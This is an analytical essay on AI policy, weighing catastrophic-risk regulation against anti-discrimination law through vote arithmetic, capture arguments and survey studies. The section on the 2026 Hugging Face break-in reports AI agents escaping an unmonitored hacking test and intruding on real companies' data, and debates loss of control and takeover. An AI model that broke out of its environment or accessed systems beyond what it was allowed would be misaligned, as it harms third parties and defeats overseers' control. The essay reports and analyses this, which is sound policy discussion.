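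Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save a million people who are alive today. The second reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the second programme saves 8,000 lives on average, and the government should obviously choose the first. But suppose future people count too, and ten quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) of them will live if humanity survives. The second programme then saves 10 billion lives on average, ten thousand times as many as the first.

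With that many future people, it comes out ahead whenever it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in ten billion. Nobody can tell a reduction that small from none. Some estimates of the future population are much larger. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) make fun of one with 58 zeros.

By this arithmetic, a programme that would certainly save a million lives ranks below one whose effect nobody could measure. A programme to help a million job applicants would rank even lower, since somebody would first have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. Loi and colleagues deny that any such number exists. They hold that a benefit to some people cannot simply outweigh a violation of other people's basic rights, and they think the arithmetic hides this view because it is hard to put into numbers. Richards and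 colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists.

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe never do this calculation, though. They may worry about an engineered pandemic for the same reasons they worry about a flood. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but they object to the mathematics that often comes with that belief.

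Some estimates of the danger are also now so high that the argument holds without counting future people. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. A law that cut the chance from 10 percent to 9 would save 80 million living people on average. The table compares the three versions of the extinction programme. The rival programme saves a million people in each case.

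| People who count | Fall in the chance of extinction | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive now | one in a million | 8,000 |
| 10 quadrillion, mostly in the future | one in a million | 10 billion |
| 8 billion alive now | one percentage point | 80 million |

The last row shows that people can put catastrophe first without being longtermists. Present harms still come second, which is little comfort to rights groups. But the question becomes whether anyone should believe the 10 percent, and Loi and colleagues have a better argument on that. We can learn the chance of heads by tossing a coin many times, but an estimate of extinction by AI is a personal judgment about something that has never happened. The effect of one law on that chance is even harder to judge. Still, a chance that nobody can estimate well isn't necessarily zero, and a government has to decide how much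 to spend on it.

Loi and colleagues also suggest how a rights group could use the longtermists' own reasoning. Human rights violations may weaken democracies, weaker democracies may fail to cooperate, and without cooperation governments may fail to stop an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, although they say this needs research. If they are right, longtermists have a reason to support discrimination law, at least while it seems a good way to protect the distant future.

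The override doesn't necessarily stop two groups from signing the same list of demands, as EDRi and the Future of Life Institute did in 2021, but it becomes a problem when a legislator offers to pass only half the list.

### Warnings that suit the companies

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies have found a new defence. They talk about the enormous harm AI might do one day, which makes discrimination look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control AI. Loi and colleagues add that this danger is never bad for business, because the companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and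 profits no longer matter if it does not.

Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the warning about extinction, praised the voluntary rules of American AI companies a few seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits his theory but does not establish that the warning led to the weakening, since companies had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against the act. He also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its signatories. He thinks it more likely that the companies noticed how well the story worked, and does not claim to have found a plot.

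Timnit Gebru made a similar charge in October 2026, two days after Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. According to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru complained that executives market unreliable products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so that they will not be "liable through existing laws". That would matter to rights groups even if no new law were likely, because much of their work is applying existing laws to new software.

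The policies that companies ask for give the charge some support. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of a catastrophe for civilisation but wants to start with transparency laws. He argues that these would supply the evidence for stricter laws, and that overly prescriptive rules could give the appearance of safety without improving it. He may be sincere, but a company that wanted light regulation would propose the same thing.

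Still, a company that tries to avoid regulation by telling governments its product might kill everyone may get stricter rules instead. Swoboda and colleagues expect this, and Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests they may be right. Anthropic had warned large companies about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Then Amazon told the White House that someone could bypass the safeguards on Fable, another Anthropic model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to withdraw both altogether.

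Some of the best-known warnings have also come from people who quit these companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Fortune groups him with Leike, Coxon and Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. On TPT, a Minnesota public television station, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also calls the warnings regulatory capture. Ramkumar answered that someone who has left the company does not necessarily gain from the regulations.

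People at large technology companies have also used the rights groups' argument. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the current problems of AI deserved our full attention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued alongside Richards that extinction by AI should not be a global priority, is a Google vice president. Anyone who distrusts warnings from people with a financial interest has the same reason to distrust their reassurances.

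A warning of catastrophe can be true even when it is self-serving, so it helps to judge the danger separately from the politics of talking about it. Rights groups do not have to prove that anybody is lying, because even a sincere warning can help a company escape a discrimination suit. They would have a strong case if they could show that talk of catastrophe led a particular government to drop or weaken a particular duty, but the von der Leyen example does not show that.

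### Who gets invited

A woman whom hiring software has rejected knows something a legislator needs to hear, but she probably can't advise him on how to keep an AI agent inside a test environment. If he wants to solve that problem, he will invite people who understand the model, many of whom work for the company that built it or for a security agency.

Loi and colleagues object that talk of catastrophe turns a political choice into an engineering problem. In their view, it leads people to ask how to align a superintelligence they assume will arrive, rather than which AI systems they want and who should build them. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has called the idea of artificial general intelligence "the argument to end all arguments". In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) ask whether a democratic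 majority anywhere wants such systems. They also distrust industry leaders who want to profit from introducing a dangerous technology and then take charge of protecting people from it.

The response to Mythos is a recent example. Anthropic used a scheme called Project Glasswing to brief a coalition of companies on the threat to their systems. The abilities behind that threat could also affect elections and workers' livelihoods. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that the organisations that study those effects "are not at the table", though it accepts that the scheme can be seen as a cybersecurity response to a cybersecurity problem.

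Safety groups' control over who is invited to policy discussions can be exaggerated. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI Insight Forums. But only one of the nine forums was entirely about existential risk, according to Bender and Hanna, who regret that the subject got any attention there.

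Rights groups need technical experts too, since testing hiring software for bias takes statistics. Loi and colleagues also think AI companies are right to prioritize tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Their complaint makes most sense as one about whom the experts work for and who decides what they investigate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Critics of catastrophe talk have often called the danger speculative. In November 2025, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* examined two works that predicted disaster within a decade and traced both to the same chain of reasoning, in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and turns lethal because its goals differ from ours. Two years earlier, Lazar and colleagues had argued that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with help from AI could probably do much sooner.

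Their argument counts against worrying mainly about machines that act alone, not against worrying about catastrophe. Someone who uses a chatbot to grow a pathogen is a rogue human, and safety groups want frontier laws partly because of such people. Swoboda and colleagues add that we may have to study the worst scenarios to learn which human failings are most dangerous.

In July 2026, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that two of OpenAI's most capable models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), OpenAI had given hundreds of AI agents an impossible hacking task in an insecure environment and had not monitored them.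 The agents got onto the internet and into five of Hugging Face's datasets, probably in search of the answers. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic blamed a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped write a report on the OpenAI incident for the evaluation group METR, said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf completely disagrees. She says METR did not have the system logs and read too much into the agents' messages, and that the agents pursued a goal OpenAI had trained them to pursue. She thinks talk of rogue machines is convenient for OpenAI because it makes the models sound powerful and shifts blame away from the company.

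Khlaaf is persuasive about who was responsible, but OpenAI still lost control of its agents, which attacked Hugging Face when it did not want them to. Negligence explains how that could happen. Since July 2026, loss of control has no longer been hypothetical. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction, because getting into five datasets falls far short of killing everyone. Cotra's percentage is a personal judgment of the kind Loi and colleagues distrust.

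The incidents also give Richards and colleagues some reason to reconsider their position. They did not give extinction priority, partly because they expected us to see the danger coming, at checkpoints such as a fully automated economy or AI control of weapons of mass destruction. An attack by escaped agents was not on their list, but it is something like a warning sign, and anyone who argues that there will be such signs ought to reassess the danger after seeing one.

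Khlaaf accepts that people could build AI in a way that leads to a runaway catastrophe, as they did with the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, but she says the cause would be negligence, not the machine's intelligence. When she worked at OpenAI, she told colleagues that she did not believe the worst predictions, but that anyone who did should want regulation as strict as the nuclear industry's. She now wants compulsory government audits of AI companies' practices as well as their models, by auditors who are independent of the companies and have all the information they need, and a safety group could agree to most of that.

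Other critics of the industry drew different conclusions from the incidents. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation, treated the OpenAI break-in as a matter of public safety and called for a congressional investigation. On 14 September, two left-leaning American publications ran articles taking opposite sides. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in *The Intercept*, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

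People at the Distributed AI Research Institute have changed their position least. Gebru, its founder, was still calling the claims of existential risk overblown in October. In May, before the break-in, its research director, Alex Hanna, had criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding an event on the existential threat of AI where data centres and labour came up only in passing. Hanna's guest on the podcast, the technology-policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected to the alliance itself. She called it a fallacy to conclude that progressives and effective altruists should be friends because both oppose the technology industry's right wing. She also thought effective altruists' funding of congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks made the mistake more tempting.

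AI Now has kept its conclusion, but some of its language has moved closer to that of the people it disagrees with. According to a November 2026 summary in the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". According to another, from October, her colleague Kate Brennan steered a *New York Times* discussion away from abstract risk and towards companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". Franzen reports that Coxon had resigned from Anthropic seven weeks earlier, complaining that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

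## The case for keeping catastrophic-risk law narrow

Like rights groups, some supporters of catastrophic-risk rules would keep the two causes apart. They want a law that covers pathogens and cyberattacks but not hiring software, because a broader law could lose them votes. Opponents of AI regulation suspect that fear of catastrophe is a pretext for controlling much else, and linking the two causes gives them some reason to think so.

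### Four dangers and no others

In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) proposed federal licensing of the most advanced AI models. They mentioned bias and privacy among the problems Congress should consider, but left both out of their framework, which covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. A developer would need a licence to release a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The licensing evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against those four dangers, so a model that helped employers discriminate could still pass.

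The senators wrote that their framework would come "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks. In December 2024, they and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned it into a bill. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, says the bill deals "exclusively" with extreme risks. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "bipartisan launchpad" in the group's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*. Some safety researchers wanted a broader framework. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, urged the senators to add the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

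The four senators said they wanted "a framework that can become law", but they did not write that a clause on discrimination would lose votes. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, came closer to giving that reason. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, a reporter asked him whether to expect a sweeping package or more targeted bills. He said he was working out which elements would do the most good and "command sufficient support to be able to pass". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

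### A legislature of one hundred

Suppose a bill needs 51 of 100 votes in a legislature. A narrow version deals only with catastrophic risk. A wide version also requires employers to test their hiring software for bias.

| Members | Number | Narrow bill | Wide bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want catastrophic-risk rules and would accept the employer duty | 40 | yes | yes |
| Want catastrophic-risk rules but refuse the employer duty | 15 | yes | no |
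| Will vote for an AI bill only if it includes the employer duty | 9 | no | yes |
| Oppose both bills | 36 | no | no |
| **Votes in favour** | | **55** | **49** |

Adding the employer duty gains 9 votes and loses 15, so the narrow bill passes and the wide one fails. The 40 members who would vote for either bill don't affect which one gets more votes. If the duty instead gained 15 votes and lost 9, the wide bill would pass with 55 votes and the narrow one would fail with 49. The case for a narrow bill therefore depends on the factual claim that adding the duty loses more votes than it gains. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, the answer usually depends on members of both parties.

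Rights groups can also change the result by persuading members to hold out. If five of the 40 refused to vote for the narrow bill without the employer duty, it would get only 50 votes and fail. The wide bill would still have 49, so neither would pass. The wide bill might pass with a weaker duty that required only the companies that sell hiring software to test it. If three of the fifteen could accept that and the bill kept its other supporters, it would pass with 52 votes.

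The two sides could also agree on the odds and still want different bills. Suppose the narrow bill has a 60 percent chance of passing and the wide one 40 percent. Widening the bill would cut the chance of success by a third for a safety group worried about pandemics, but raise it from zero to 40 percent for a rights group worried about hiring.

### Employers in every district

A duty on everyone who uses hiring software would also give many more businesses a reason to object, including supermarkets and hospitals in every congressional district. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its heaviest duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political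 Opposition* (2026) reports a law firm's view that this focus, which leaves out most deployers, may have avoided the obstacles that stopped earlier bills.

Even the narrow draft annoyed some companies. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the draft's audits could put trade secrets at risk. But a legislator can more easily face opposition from a dozen technology companies than from every large employer in the area they represent.

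Another argument for a narrow law is that testing for catastrophic risks and testing for discrimination require different evidence and expertise. To find out whether a model helps people grow a pathogen, an evaluator can give it to some novices before release, give others only textbooks, and compare how far they get. An evaluator checking whether hiring software turns away older applicants needs to know who applied and who was rejected, and usually only the employer has those records. The four senators wanted their regulator to hire AI scientists and specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, who would have no particular skill in employment statistics. A California Assembly committee analysis draws a similar contrast between frontier models and the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems.

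The regulator would already have plenty to do without also overseeing hiring software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, let alone loss of control.

This is a good reason for separate tests and staff, but a weak one for separate laws. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates both lettuce and pacemakers without expecting the same inspector to understand both. The greater risk is that an agency with two jobs will drop one when ministers change their priorities, as Britain's AI institute did with bias in 2025.

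### How bias became a party matter

Bias was already a point of dispute in American AI policy in July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee took up a bill to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft supported the bill, but Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, did not. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he complained that the standards agency behind the institute counted the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks of AI. The committee approved the bill but also adopted Cruz's amendment to stop federal agencies from issuing guidance that, for example, AI should be "designed in an equitable way", according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) calls it the "no woke AI"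 amendment.

Supporters of a narrow law could take this as a warning, since work on bias had given a Republican a reason to attack an institute that tested dangerous models. But it also shows a limit of their strategy, because even if a sponsor leaves discrimination out of a bill, an opponent can bring the subject back in an amendment.

A year later, on 23 July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and told an audience in Washington that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. It attributes this to "diversity, equity, and inclusion"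 (DEI), which it calls "an existential threat to reliable AI". Less than two years earlier, Kamala Harris had used the word "existential" to describe the harm done by biased facial recognition.

The order's definition of DEI helps explain why the subject is so partisan. It covers distorting facts about race or sex, using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and "discrimination on the basis of race or sex". Both parties therefore say they oppose discrimination, but they disagree about what it is. Suppose hiring software recommends 30 of every 100 white applicants and 18 of every 100 black applicants. A rights group would see possible discrimination and want the company to explain or correct the gap. Someone who shares the order's outlook might call the correction discrimination, because the software would now take race into account. An auditor has to decide which of these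 to count as bias, and either decision will anger one of the parties, whereas members of Congress have no comparable disagreement about whether a new pathogen is bad.

The order does less than its title suggests. It requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be "truthful" and ideologically neutral. Companies can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, and it does not change the law on discrimination in hiring.

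It is also about race and sex, not age, disability or privacy, so the English tutor's complaint about an age limit would not count as "woke" by its definition. A duty to check for age bias might therefore lose fewer than fifteen votes in the imaginary legislature, though employers could still object to the cost. The partisan argument for leaving discrimination out of a bill is much stronger for race than for the rest of what the rights groups want.

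### What narrowness has achieved in Congress

The narrow approach has had some success. On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their 269-page draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this took only seven weeks. In late 2025, many of the narrower bills on children's online safety also won support from both parties, while broader ones exposed disagreements over enforcement and state law, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

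However, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. In the Senate, talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by late September, even though Cruz had described a bill limited to biological and nuclear threats. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Leaving discrimination out was not enough to get a bill passed, though a wider bill might have done even worse.

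The House draft's narrow scope also lost it some goodwill. In the Insurance Journal (2026), Public Citizen complained that the draft did not address discrimination in housing, employment or algorithms. The group also distrusted leaving oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act.

Critics of a narrow law can fairly reply that it only postpones the argument. The House draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Once a federal bill overrides state laws, its sponsors have to decide which ones survive, and they are soon arguing about the subjects they left out. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption, partly because state laws did far more for child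 safety and consumer protection. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of the preemption clause.

Carson, who had welcomed the senators' narrow bill in 2024, raised a similar problem with the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the act was meant to preempt only state laws on catastrophic risk. In a statement from ARI, he warned that loose drafting might extend the preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers. A rights group has good reason to oppose a bill that creates narrow duties but preempts a wide range of state laws.

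Another reply is that a broad coalition can gain more votes than it loses. California's 2025 frontier law is an ambiguous example. According to an Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors included Encode Justice and an economic-justice group, and its supporters included trade unions, safety groups and Anthropic. But the bill was about frontier models, so the example suggests that a narrow law can attract a broad alliance. That is encouraging for safety groups, but much less so for anyone who hoped the alliance would produce a rule on hiring.

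### Bootleggers and Baptists

Opponents of AI regulation are suspicious of an alliance of people with different motives. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument in an essay in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

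His main idea came from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1976 joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. Yandle recalled in 1983 that he was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose expensive rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* adds that the bootleggers might not have got the ban if their profits had been the only argument for it, so they needed the Baptists.

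In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) moved the story to 1920s Prohibition and applied it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the largest banks, and Congress passed a long law, but the same banks are now much larger.

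Yandle's story is an unflattering version of the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommend. Stix and Maas see such agreements as a way to get useful laws passed, while Andreessen sees sincere campaigners helping a cartel. Which description fits depends on what the rule does, so a coalition that includes AI companies should look closely at who would find the rule hardest to comply with.

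Andreessen also criticizes the rights groups. He puts "AI ethicist" beside "AI safety expert" in a list of people who are "paid to be doomers", and he calls algorithmic bias the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. In his view, campaigners who spent years pressing social media companies to remove content now want to control what AI can output. He expects any system of restrictions to grow, because officials and activists will keep asking for more once it exists.

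This fits an argument about chatbots better than one about hiring, since the tutor wanted a company to consider her application, not to stop anyone from speaking. But Andreessen's prediction about growth fairly describes the linking strategy, in which campaigners use the fear of pandemics to get inspectors appointed and then ask them to check hiring software as well. A safety group seeking a senator's vote for the inspectors may prefer that its allies not announce the second step.

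Andreessen admits that the arguments of people who fear AI catastrophe deserve an answer on the merits, not just an attack on their motives. He argues that AI is code that people own and control, that it has no goals, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also asks what evidence could prove these people wrong, then spends several paragraphs comparing them to an apocalyptic cult. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, objects that calling people a cult does not answer their question, although he too sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

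Jacobs is right about this. Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing laws whether or not drink ruins families, so their profits are no evidence of whether it does. The toaster comparison also looks weak now, because OpenAI's agents did not need to be alive to break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A DMV for AI

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, made the same charge in October 2025, when he was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was answering an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin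 its AI is not woke*. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing".

Sacks had left the post by August 2026, when he repeated the charge on a podcast. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote, in response to another speaker on the podcast, that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what it contains. Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks then warned that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. He said models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the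 same constraints, moved ahead.

One can check Amodei's claim against the bills. A rule that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue is unlikely to crush a start-up, although it may discourage one from growing past the limit. The licensing system the four senators proposed would be a more serious barrier, and the senators themselves worried that it could keep out new companies. A duty on every business that uses hiring software, with no exemption for small ones, would fit Yandle's pattern better than either, since a large employer can spread the cost of an audit over thousands of applicants. The capture argument therefore gives safety groups another reason to keep their bills narrow and rights groups a reason to exempt small employers from theirs.

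Kahn concedes that restaurant chains probably comply with food-safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Sacks may be right about Anthropic's motives and right that an AI regulator would be slow, but neither point shows that AI would be safe without regulation.

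## Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

Talk of catastrophe could reduce concern about present harms or increase it. The effect may differ between what people worry about, what the media cover, and what legislatures and funders do. For example, a voter can worry about hiring software as much as before while her newspaper stops covering it and her senator spends the year on pandemics.

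### Five headlines

The best evidence is about how worried people are. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich report three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across subjects.

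Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, a "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

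The first study took place on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and nobody could take part twice. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
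|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
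| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the values upwards.

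The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms, and six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive. Even after reading the headlines, participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate ones.

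The only real sign of crowding out is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question of a larger sample three weeks later, in their third study, the fall did not recur. This doesn't rule out an effect, but the published figures for the third study imply a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. If reading headlines about catastrophe makes present harms seem less serious, the difference is probably very small.

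Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, although one would expect the end of humanity to score higher than a biased hiring decision. Perhaps they gave a high rating to anything that sounded bad. If so, we can learn little from small changes in the ratings, whether up or down.

The study offers slight support for the hope that concern spreads. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, nearly two thirds of their effect on existential risks. The increase was smaller in the third experiment and not significant after adjustment. Even if the increase is real, it may only mean that people who have just read about AI escaping human control think AI is powerful, and therefore capable of nearly anything. People can believe this without wanting employers to check their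 hiring software. The first experiment included a petition for responsible AI development, and the second measured support for AI policies, but the article concentrates on the three ratings.

Rating scales are also a weak test of crowding out, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a senator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. By 2024 everyone in the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not of the whole debate. They also took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People who now find a catastrophe easier to imagine might react differently, although nothing in the results suggests that they would become less concerned about present harms.

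Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present problems. Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written a 2023 article asking whether avoiding extinction was really an urgent priority, welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons.

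The third experiment partly replicated the first two, but there is still little independent evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, calls the question contested and relies only on Hoes and Gilardi for whether warnings reduce individuals' concern about present harms. It treats their result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction theory, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

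### Eighty-two students

A much smaller survey came closer to testing the linking strategy, because it asked about support for policy. Daniel Friedrich surveyed 82 students in late 2023, as part of a four-week project for a course on AI governance. Some answered questions about AI safety before questions about AI bias, and others answered them in the opposite order. Those who began with safety were more supportive of policy on bias, with a coefficient of 0.23. Starting with either subject did not reduce concern about the other. People who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Friedrich concluded that the two causes were "memetic allies, rather than rivals".

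A sample of 82 is too small to support a firm conclusion. If the 0.23 is a standardised coefficient, as is usual in this kind of survey, its 95 percent interval runs from almost zero to about 0.45, so the effect could be substantial or too small to matter. Friedrich also made six comparisons, testing three outcomes (how important people thought the problem was, and their support for policy and for research funding) in both directions, and only one was significant. If the order of the questions had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26 percent chance of at least one significant result.

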